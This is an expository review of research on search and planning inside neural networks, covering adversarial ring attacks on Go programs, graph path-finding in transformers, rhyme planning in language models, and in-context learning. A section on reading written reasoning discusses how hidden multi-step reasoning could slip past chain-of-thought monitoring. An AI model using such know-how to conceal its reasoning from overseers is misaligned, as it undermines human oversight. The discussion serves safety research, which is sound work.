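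People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used it to win more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online. The attack also works against other programs, so the error is not unique to KataGo.

A general procedure for finding a group's liberties would treat a ring like any other group. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the networks learn a simpler method because large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and handling them correctly would take up capacity that is more useful elsewhere.

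In comments on Du's post, the developer describes how such a method could go wrong. An eye is an empty area enclosed by a group, and a group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Suppose a network counts eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone. A count passed along a line of stones stops at the end, but one passed around a ring can return to where it began and be added again, making a group with too few eyes look safe.

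Researchers have not confirmed this mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared boards that differed by one stone that broke the ring, and found that a few channels at layer 26 changed sharply. Those channels are a likely source of the error, but the comparison does not show what they compute. If the explanation is right, the network has learned a step-by-step procedure that works for most groups and fails on loops. The defeats would then be evidence against a fully general procedure, but not proof that the network only matches stored patterns. The maze network that filled in dead ends had a similar limit, because its method suited mazes without loops.

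In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences. They then trained an attacker against each defended program, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-made ring positions to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

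The third result shows that convolution is not the only cause. A transformer might still learn a faulty procedure if rings are equally rare in its training. Ju and colleagues' mixed network did better, losing 23.9% of games to the original attacker, compared with 70.4% for the convolutional network. But they did not retrain the attacker against it, and Tseng and colleagues' defended programs also did well until the attacker was retrained against them.

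The nine rounds of training are the most informative about what the networks learn. By the end, the defender could usually beat every earlier attacker, but it still lost to rings with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. The network had learned to deal with particular kinds of ring, but not a rule that covered the rest.

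## Path-finding and graph search in transformers

In chess and Go, researchers rarely know how many steps a decision requires, or which patterns would let a network skip them. Artificial graph tasks let them control both. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The network receives a list of edges, a start node and a goal, and has to output a path or just its first step. Researchers can set the distance to the goal, which determines how far the network must look ahead. They can also relabel the nodes and shuffle the edges for every example, so that the network can't infer the answer from a node's name or its place in the list.

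A star graph is one of the simplest cases. It has several branches of equal length that run out from a centre, which is node 7 here:

```
7 – 3 – 9 – 1
7 – 5 – 2 – 8
7 – 6 – 4 – 10
```

If the goal is 8, the correct first step is 5. All three branches look alike from the centre, so the network has to find this step by connecting 8 to 2 and 2 to 5. A network that has only learned to pick one of the centre's neighbours will be right a third of the time, so higher accuracy means that the network uses information from further along the branch.

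Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that path-finding has the same structure as simple logical proofs. Each edge can stand for a statement such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", so a path from one node to another is a proof.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so only one path leads from the root to any goal. After training on 150,000 trees, the network produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It works backwards from the goal:

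1. For every edge from A to B, the first layer copies A to B's position in the list. A probe could then recover the complete edge from B's activations with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before this layer.
2. The first layer also copies the goal to the last token, where the network will choose its next node.
3. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that leads to the node reached so far, and copies that node's parent to the last token. If the tree contains A → B → G and the goal is G, the network adds B and then A.

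With six layers, the network can climb five edges in one forward pass. To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head supplies only that node, the swap should not hurt performance, and the network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching provides, because it tests what each head contributes as well as whether the head matters.

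For more distant goals, the network climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them to the main path later. When the researchers replaced these pieces with pieces from other trees, the effect was negligible for goals up to five edges away and large beyond that. In hard cases, the network also favours children that have children of their own, since a childless node other than the goal is a dead end.

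A single network can contain both an algorithm and a heuristic. The algorithm clearly looks ahead, but it doesn't compare candidates, because only one path leads up a tree from any node.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues used directed graphs without loops, in which a node can have several parents and a path may branch in either direction. They found that their six-layer transformers work on every node at once. Each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges overlapping sets.

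In a chain of eight edges, 1 → 2 → 3 → … → 9, the set stored at node 1 grows as follows if every merge is as large as possible.

| After layer | What node 1 adds | Set at node 1 | Reach in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 2, from the list of edges | 1–2 | 1 |
| 2 | The set at node 2, which holds 2–3 | 1–3 | 2 |
| 3 | The set at node 3, which holds 3–5 | 1–5 | 4 |
| 4 | The set at node 5, which holds 5–9 | 1–9 | 8 |

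The reach doubles because the other nodes' sets are growing too. Four layers cover eight edges, while Brinkmann and colleagues' network would need nine layers to climb that far from the goal alone. The method resembles the spreading numbers in the maze example but covers distance much faster. It also collects information about wrong branches, so a network can choose between the start node's neighbours by checking which of their sets contains the goal.

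To find this procedure, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time, kept those that affected the answer, and worked out which nodes each one depended on. They then looked for an unbroken series of merges linking every node on the correct path to the output, and found one in almost all examples from the trained networks but not in an untrained network. The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. This may explain why one network, trained on look-ahead of up to 12 steps, managed 13 and 14 steps but no more, although six layers of perfect doubling would reach 32.

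*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) found an even faster rate on a slightly different task, in which simplified transformers were trained to decide whether two nodes are connected. The distance a network with L layers could handle was limited to 3^L edges. A two-layer network was over 99% accurate for connected nodes fewer than nine edges apart and unreliable for those further apart. A three-layer network's limit was 27 edges. The trained weights combined an algorithm with a heuristic.

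### Choosing edges by distance

A network may also find a path without tracing it in advance. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. The networks reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, though two layers are too few to follow a long path one edge at a time. The researchers propose that the networks give every edge a position, as on a map, and repeatedly choose the available edge closest to the goal.

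The map comes from spectral graph theory. Each edge of the graph becomes a point, and two points are linked if their edges share a node. These links define a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each linked pair i and j, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of links at point i. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero scaling factors give each point coordinates that tend to put closely connected points near each other.

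In a corridor 1–2–3–4–5, the first such eigenvector gives the four edges these coordinates:

| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

Suppose the path has reached node 3 and the goal is node 5. The only edge at the goal has coordinate −1. The two edges at node 3 are 2–3, which is 1.71 away from that coordinate, and 3–4, which is 0.29 away, so the method takes 3–4 to node 4.

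In the trained networks, distances between the activations for different edges correlated at up to 0.92 with distances on the spectral map. Some second-layer heads attended to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal. When Cohen and colleagues programmed the method directly, it solved 99.32% of the test cases. They predicted that a network would need at least as many activations per token as the graph has possible edges, which is 45 for ten nodes. A network with 64 activations per token learned the task, but one with 32 learned it only when the researchers limited the graphs to 25 edges.

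The evidence is mostly correlational, because the researchers did not move an edge on the network's map to see whether the path changed. Another measure of distance could produce a similar correlation, and a narrow network might fail for other reasons. If the account is correct, the network compares its options by a criterion without representing the route that follows. It would then meet the condition for comparing alternatives but not the one for representing future actions, whereas the network that climbs trees meets only the second.

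### Attention running back from the target

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to name the first step toward a target in star graphs. When it succeeded on graphs with four or five branches, the last token attended to the target in early layers and to edges progressively closer to the centre in later layers.

The researchers also measured what share of the attention to edges fell on the correct branch. If attention is spread evenly over k branches, this share is 1/k. The share was close to 1/k in networks that had failed to learn the task, and well above it in successful networks when there were three or more branches. With two branches, even a successful network had a share of about one half. It might follow either branch and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the target.

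This looks like the backward climb in trees, but Xu and colleagues inferred it from attention weights without changing them. The mistakes of larger models support the same reading. When they tested a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on longer branches than it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. The model had apparently worked backward from the target and stopped too soon.

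### Why training can miss an easy solution

A transformer can carry out all four procedures, but it doesn't always learn them in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to write the whole path through a star graph. They scored about 1/d on graphs with d branches, no better than picking a branch at random. This happened with transformers trained from scratch, with the pretrained language model GPT-2, and with Mamba, a recurrent design.

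The cause is the usual way of training language models, in which the network predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in its input. For the path 7, 5, 2, 8, its input contains 7 and 5 when it predicts 2, so it can look up the edge that leaves 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Only the first step, 5, requires look-ahead, and that step alone gives the network very little to learn from. If the solution combines l operations and there are C candidates for each, training has to find one combination among C^l. With ten candidates for each of five operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct operations scores no better than one with none.

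To confirm that the networks had learned the cheat, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. But when the researchers trained networks to write the path backwards from the goal, even small ones learned the task, because every step was then a simple lookup.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect more complex planning, such as writing a story whose backstory sets up its ending. Frydenlund (2025) disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Frydenlund reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine nodes, but found that small changes made the task learnable. One was to hide some of the earlier path tokens during training, or replace them with random ones. To predict 2 without seeing 5, the network must work back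 from 8, which is also part of finding 5, so training can reward partial progress. On this view, the star task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself, so failure on it is weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. However, the changes worked less well as the branches became longer or more numerous.

Where the network stores the graph also matters. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) had the network memorize a single star graph during training, instead of giving it a new graph in each input. The network then learned to find paths to goals it had not practised.

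### The right examples, and graphs that are too large

Saparov and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the training graphs. Randomly generated graphs rarely require more than one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on them did poorly at five steps, even though it had seen some such cases in training. They therefore built a "balanced" set in which every amount of look-ahead was equally common and known heuristics did not help. A network trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on all three kinds of test graph, including stars.

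Even with ideal data, fewer of the 14 training runs learned the task as the researchers increased the maximum number of nodes, until almost none did. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they say much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny, with as few as 16 activations per token in the main experiments, so their results are weak evidence about frontier language models.

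### How many steps a network can discover

Saparov and colleagues' success seems to contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan's failure. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing the ability to carry out a strategy within one forward pass from the ability to discover it in training. A mixture of near and distant goals lets a network learn a short version of the strategy and then repeat its steps, while a network that sees only distant goals has to discover the whole strategy at once.

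To measure discovery alone, they trained each network on star graphs of a single depth (the number of edges from the centre to the target) and scored only the first step. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model did detectably better than chance.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
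| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

More parameters mainly helped models handle more branches. The small transformer could not handle ten branches even at depth three, while every fine-tuned model could. But GPT-4o got only two steps deeper than the small transformer. The small transformer did not reach depth four when given more layers, more heads or more activations per token.

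The training records support the distinction between discovery and execution. Networks first learned to name any neighbour of the centre. Then they either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorize their training graphs. No model trained only at depth six beat chance there, yet models trained at depth five could apply what they had learned at depths of up to eight. (In one passage, Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o got four steps beyond its training depth, which would make nine.)

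These limits are approximate. A model counted as successful if it beat chance with any one of five branch numbers. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth six, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results also varied erratically with the number of branches. At depth five, GPT-4o was nearly perfect with ten branches but failed with four, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but not with two, three or ten. This looks more like luck in finding the strategy than a fixed limit. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and more data or more training runs might have let it reach greater depths. OpenAI does not offer public fine-tuning of GPT-5.4, so depth seven is a lower bound on what it could discover.

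### Writing out the steps

In the same study, Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the path back from the target before answering. The language models then solved graphs of depth 20 after about 20 training updates. Each written token starts a new forward pass, which only has to look up one edge. The limit of five to eight steps therefore applies to a single pass, not to a system that can write out its reasoning.

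Writing out the search steps doesn't remove every difficulty. A path traced back through a star graph never reaches a junction, but a search through a general graph must sometimes backtrack from a branch. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then returns to the last junction with an unexplored branch. Three layers were enough for all the graph sizes they tried, but training still became harder as the graphs grew.

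*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows with N² to do this kind of written search, where N is the number of nodes and size means heads × activations per token × bits of precision. With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough. In the two-layer design, the first layer records which node precedes each token, and two heads in the second layer score the possible moves. One head gives a high score to every unvisited child of the current node and cancels the score of any child already visited. The other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back.

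Additional layers let the network look ahead before each move. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can check whether the goal is within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. The check gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest path. This theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, and is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that training often fails to discover them.

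Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can produce the two-layer search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) had proved a similar result for written paths in trees, which have no alternative routes. Ma and Sojoudi's proof covers directed graphs with loops and dead ends. Every training example shows a search that visits one node's children in turn, returning to that node after each. As training continues, the error approaches zero on every graph with the same number of nodes as the training graphs. The proof depends on these carefully chosen examples, and it assumes that the first layer is fixed and only the second layer's attention weights are trained.

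### What the limits suggest for reading written reasoning

Some safety researchers hope to detect dangerous plans by reading the reasoning that language models write before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. It is most reliable when a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Xu and colleagues argue that their depth ceiling supports monitoring, because a model that can't discover a long plan in its activations has to write it out.

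The argument is reasonable for strategies that a model must discover from final answers alone, but other kinds of training can exceed the limit. Xu and colleagues showed this themselves by first training the small transformer to write all its steps and then gradually deleting them from the training data. With two branches, it reached depth six without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained on final answers alone, though with more branches it still failed beyond depth three. Developers who train models to write shorter reasoning might unintentionally produce a similar effect.

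Tests on newer models use chains of facts instead of graphs. A question about the birthplace of the spouse of a film's director takes three "hops". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), found that models could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning, unless the facts had appeared together in a training document or in the prompt. They could combine a newly learned fact with one from their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no CoT reasoning* found that later models could manage two and three hops, and that their two-hop accuracy rose when the prompt contained meaningless filler tokens or repeated the question.

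*GPT 6 Astra can do a lot of multi hop reasoning* reports that the OpenAI model has a limit of roughly four to five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol, another OpenAI model. These limits can't be compared directly with depths in a star graph, because each hop requires the model to recall a fact from its weights, while the graph's edges are all in the prompt. But they show that reasoning without written steps has continued to improve since the models that Xu and colleagues tested.

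A broader measure is how long people need for tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts this time horizon at about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and estimates that it doubles every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

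Changes in design could speed this up. The post on GPT-6 Astra suggests that looping, which passes activations through the same layers more than once, especially helps hidden reasoning because it gives the model several chances to recall a fact. To track such changes, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as written reasoning. Redwood wants AI companies to share this kind of information because a new architecture could allow much more hidden reasoning than the models used to measure the current limits.

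## Planning ahead in language models

To solve a star graph, a model has to trace a whole path before it can write the first step. Ordinary text rarely requires that much planning, but a word sometimes depends on a later one. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives the example of a model asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin its answer with "An" rather than "A", the model needs some indication that "astronomer" is coming. Training a model to predict the next word therefore rewards at least a little look-ahead.

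Researchers may be able to decode a later word from a model's activations even if those activations have no effect on what it writes, so Hanna and Ameisen don't count decoding alone as evidence of latent planning. They require a representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later.
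2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

"Backward" refers to working back from a goal, as the model still writes from left to right.

### Preparing for later tokens or reusing what helps now

A model's activations can contain information about later words even if the model did nothing to prepare for them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something for use at later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the other explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the results, which they call breadcrumbs, happen to be useful later too.

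Training can produce pre-caching because later tokens use earlier activations through attention. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as used at position i. (The weights are the same at every position, but it helps to track their effects separately.) The gradient of the total error is

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, while those with j > i adjust the current computation to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse these models performed.

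The first experiment used a task in which early preparation helps. The correct output was sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs. A small transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one per step and add up the stored results later. In one version of the task, ordinary training reduced the error to 0.003, while the myopic model's error was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

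On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. GPT-2's prediction error was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In another set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger models.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories. The error was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the amount of pre-caching evidently doesn't depend on model size alone. The myopic models still learned simple grammar about as well as the normally trained ones.

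Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way that information about later tokens can arise. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature it learns for one position can also appear at others, where it may have no use. Rofin and colleagues compared each feature's effect on the next token with its effect on later ones in Gemma 2, Google's language model. The features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than others to a linear predictor of the next few tokens. The researchers consider this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

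These results are averages over large amounts of text, so they don't rule out planning in the few places where a later word imposes a strict constraint. Pre-caching is also not necessarily planning, because the stored sines are intermediate results that don't commit the model to any particular output.

### How far ahead decoding reaches

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's activations could predict each of the next eight tokens while it wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy fell with distance, especially on tasks that depend on meaning and factual knowledge. Longer look-ahead appeared only in tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. The steps in such tasks follow a pattern, so predicting them may not require a plan.

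A writer can know that two characters will quarrel before choosing the words, so planning in a long text may be easier to detect in events than in exact wording. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for events. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, and another model labelled each main event according to whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. Probes predicted these labels at least four events ahead more accurately than a baseline using the labels' overall frequency. Their advantage over predictors that used only the text so far was reliable only for the next event.

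Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models towards or away from social events. At one strength, steering OLMo towards such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering it away lowered their share by 24. In Gemma, steering in either direction lowered the share at high strengths, and much of the text broke down. They steered at every token, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model had selected an event in advance.

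### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's clearest evidence of planning is for planning one word ahead. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time. Only the model with 14 billion parameters also got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

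The researchers traced how that model chose "an". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that raised the score of "an". The "accountant" features seemed to represent the word itself and were not specific to planning.

Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct. In cases that models had got wrong, multiplying the planned word's features by five made the models much more likely to write "an". Boosting random features didn't help. Boosting the planned word's features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they had part of the mechanism but often failed to activate it. Neither zeroing nor boosting the features made much difference where the right article was "a", probably because a model can get these cases right by default.

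Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. The "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly. They tested this by changing the planned word's features while holding all the others fixed, and the effects were much weaker. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens. This is less plausible for another of their tasks, which begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" because the number that follows will be 1. Smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

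These examples meet both conditions, but the goal is only a word or two away. Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the rhyme constrains the last word of the second line before that line begins.

### A rabbit at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

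Lindsey and colleagues found active features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the final word. This suggests that the model planned possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

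The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" by activating features that tend to precede comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features caused the model to change the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". This is evidence of backward planning over several words.

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at one token at a time. This changed the final word only when done at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model normally wrote about the peaceful night, but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line didn't rhyme, but the rest of it suited the new ending.

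The features that were active without any intervention suggest that the model also forms such plans itself, but it may not always do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. They chose their detailed examples from the prompts where the method worked, about a quarter of those they tried.

### Rhymes in open models

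Other researchers can't repeat this analysis on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The largest model they analysed rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

The larger models used a different method from Claude's. They started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match. For example, when the first line ended in "stayed", the model ended the second with "laid".

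To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished both kinds of line, and it produced that rhyme equally often for each. The intervention had evidently done little to make the earlier words in the line lead up to the new rhyme.

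In a small minority of couplets, features for a particular word were active shortly before it appeared, such as a feature for "night" before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer models in ordinary prose, larger models more often adapted the surrounding phrase to fit the word. The researchers think this may be the beginning of a planning ability that is more reliable in larger models.

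Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped words into ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and found that steering a model from one family towards another at a single token could switch the rhyme of the next line. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

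To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line. If the model had written that line to lead up to "light", for example, it should often choose a word from the same rhyme family, even with nothing in the prompt to indicate a rhyme. All the models did so more often than chance. Lines written while the models were steered towards a new rhyme also led to that rhyme, at about the same rate.

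Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to questions. Steering a model towards a different noun at the question mark also changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an". They conclude that all the models they tested plan implicitly, and that this planning is stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

### One model that moves the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared what models store with what they use. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The advantage of probes at the line break over probes at the next token was greater in larger models. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

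They then patched activations from one couplet into another with a different rhyme. In most models, patching at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the completion, but patching at the line break had almost no effect. For Gemma-3 12B, replacing the activations in every layer at the line break changed none of 100 completions, even though the probes had found rhyme information there. The line break may receive a copy of this information that the model doesn't use later.

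Gemma-3-27B was the exception. Patching the last word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Patching the line break had its greatest effect at layer 33, where it switched 63% of completions to the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

Five attention heads carry most of this information from the last word to the line break. Replacing their outputs together changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. In a stricter test, replacing only the information they received from the last word changed the rhyme in 57%, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at layer 33. Random sets of heads had no effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so these percentages are uncertain, but steering produced the same pattern with much more data.

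### Why the rhyme studies disagree

| Study | Models | Where researchers could change the rhyme | Does the planned rhyme shape the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in the examples studied |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 | End of the first line | Little, except in short phrases |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models | Last word in all, line break mainly in two | Yes, more than chance |
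| *Where's the Plan?* | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 | Last word in most, line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

The two studies that compared the last word with the line break largely agree about where interventions work. Both found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen or Llama. Maar and colleagues also found one in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The studies disagree mainly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count successful steering at the last word as evidence of forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe the same result as the model repeatedly referring back to the rhyme word.

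Ma and Rui's reading is safer because changing the activations for "fright" in an early layer is much like replacing "fright" with another word. The model would produce a different rhyme even if it did not compute the rhyme until the end of the line. If changing the activations at the line break also changes the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model has prepared something, though it may have prepared only a sound and not a specific word.

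The disagreement about backward planning is harder to settle because both sides tested Qwen-3, though they used different standards. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line predicts its rhyme better than chance. A line can pass even if only its last few words lead up to the rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen's local features could produce. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme and mostly affected the output towards the end of the line.

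Hanna and Ameisen's test may instead underestimate planning. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it finished each line, which could have hidden a small benefit from better preparation. Their automatic method also missed some of the rhyme features. Together, the two studies provide evidence that many open models prepare a short way ahead, but leave it unclear whether they prepare further ahead.

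The results for "a" and "an" differ for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in how often a model used each article, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model reliably chose the right one. The second standard is harder, so a small model can meet the first without meeting it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because each kind of planning requires its own mechanism, and a model can first reduce its errors in simpler ways. As with the star graphs, ordinary training also supplies the correct earlier token, here "an", even when the model failed to predict it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output may favor planning more strongly. The models in these studies are well behind the best current ones, which may not have the same limits.

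### Candidates without a known comparison

Even a model that meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions may be working toward a single target, which would not count as search. The best hint in the rhyme studies that a model compares candidates is that "rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that suppressing one led the model to use the other. But a language model always scores many possible words, and it may have just used the one with the higher score. Lindsey and colleagues don't describe a step in which the model evaluates how good a line each ending would allow.

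Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives more directly. They compressed groups of activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much one code reveals about another. Before a model answered, its activations contained information about correct continuations that it didn't go on to write. The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and it can't show whether the model compared these continuations or used them at all.

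*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports less success in simple symbolic worlds where a model had to choose a path. A probe for the unchosen paths got both members of a matched pair right in 2.0% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Further analysis showed that a probe that can identify the chosen option may find the unchosen one by elimination.

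Sion then built pairs of worlds with the same chosen option and the same two unchosen options, but varied which unchosen option led onward. The probe identified that option 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance. Sion stresses that this doesn't prove the model lacked the information, since another method might find it. None of these language-model studies found anything like the activity neuroscientists have recorded in rats at a fork in a maze, which seems to run ahead along one path and then another.

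Rhymes could provide a better test. Researchers could make it hard to write a sensible line ending in "rabbit" while keeping the "rabbit" feature equally strong at the line break. A model that compares possible lines should then switch to "habit", while one that follows its strongest candidate should write an awkward line ending in "rabbit".

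## In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models can also pick up a task from examples in their input. Given "sea – mer, dog – chien, house –", a model may continue with "maison", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so whatever it learns from the examples must be in its activations. Some researchers think transformers do this by running an optimization procedure inside the forward pass, which would make them mesa-optimizers, but the best evidence comes from a much simpler task than translation.

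### Fitting a line in small steps

Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) and asks for the value of y when x is 3. The points lie on the line y = 2x, so the answer is 6. Least-squares regression finds such a line by choosing the slope w that makes the squared errors as small as possible. With N examples, the loss is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

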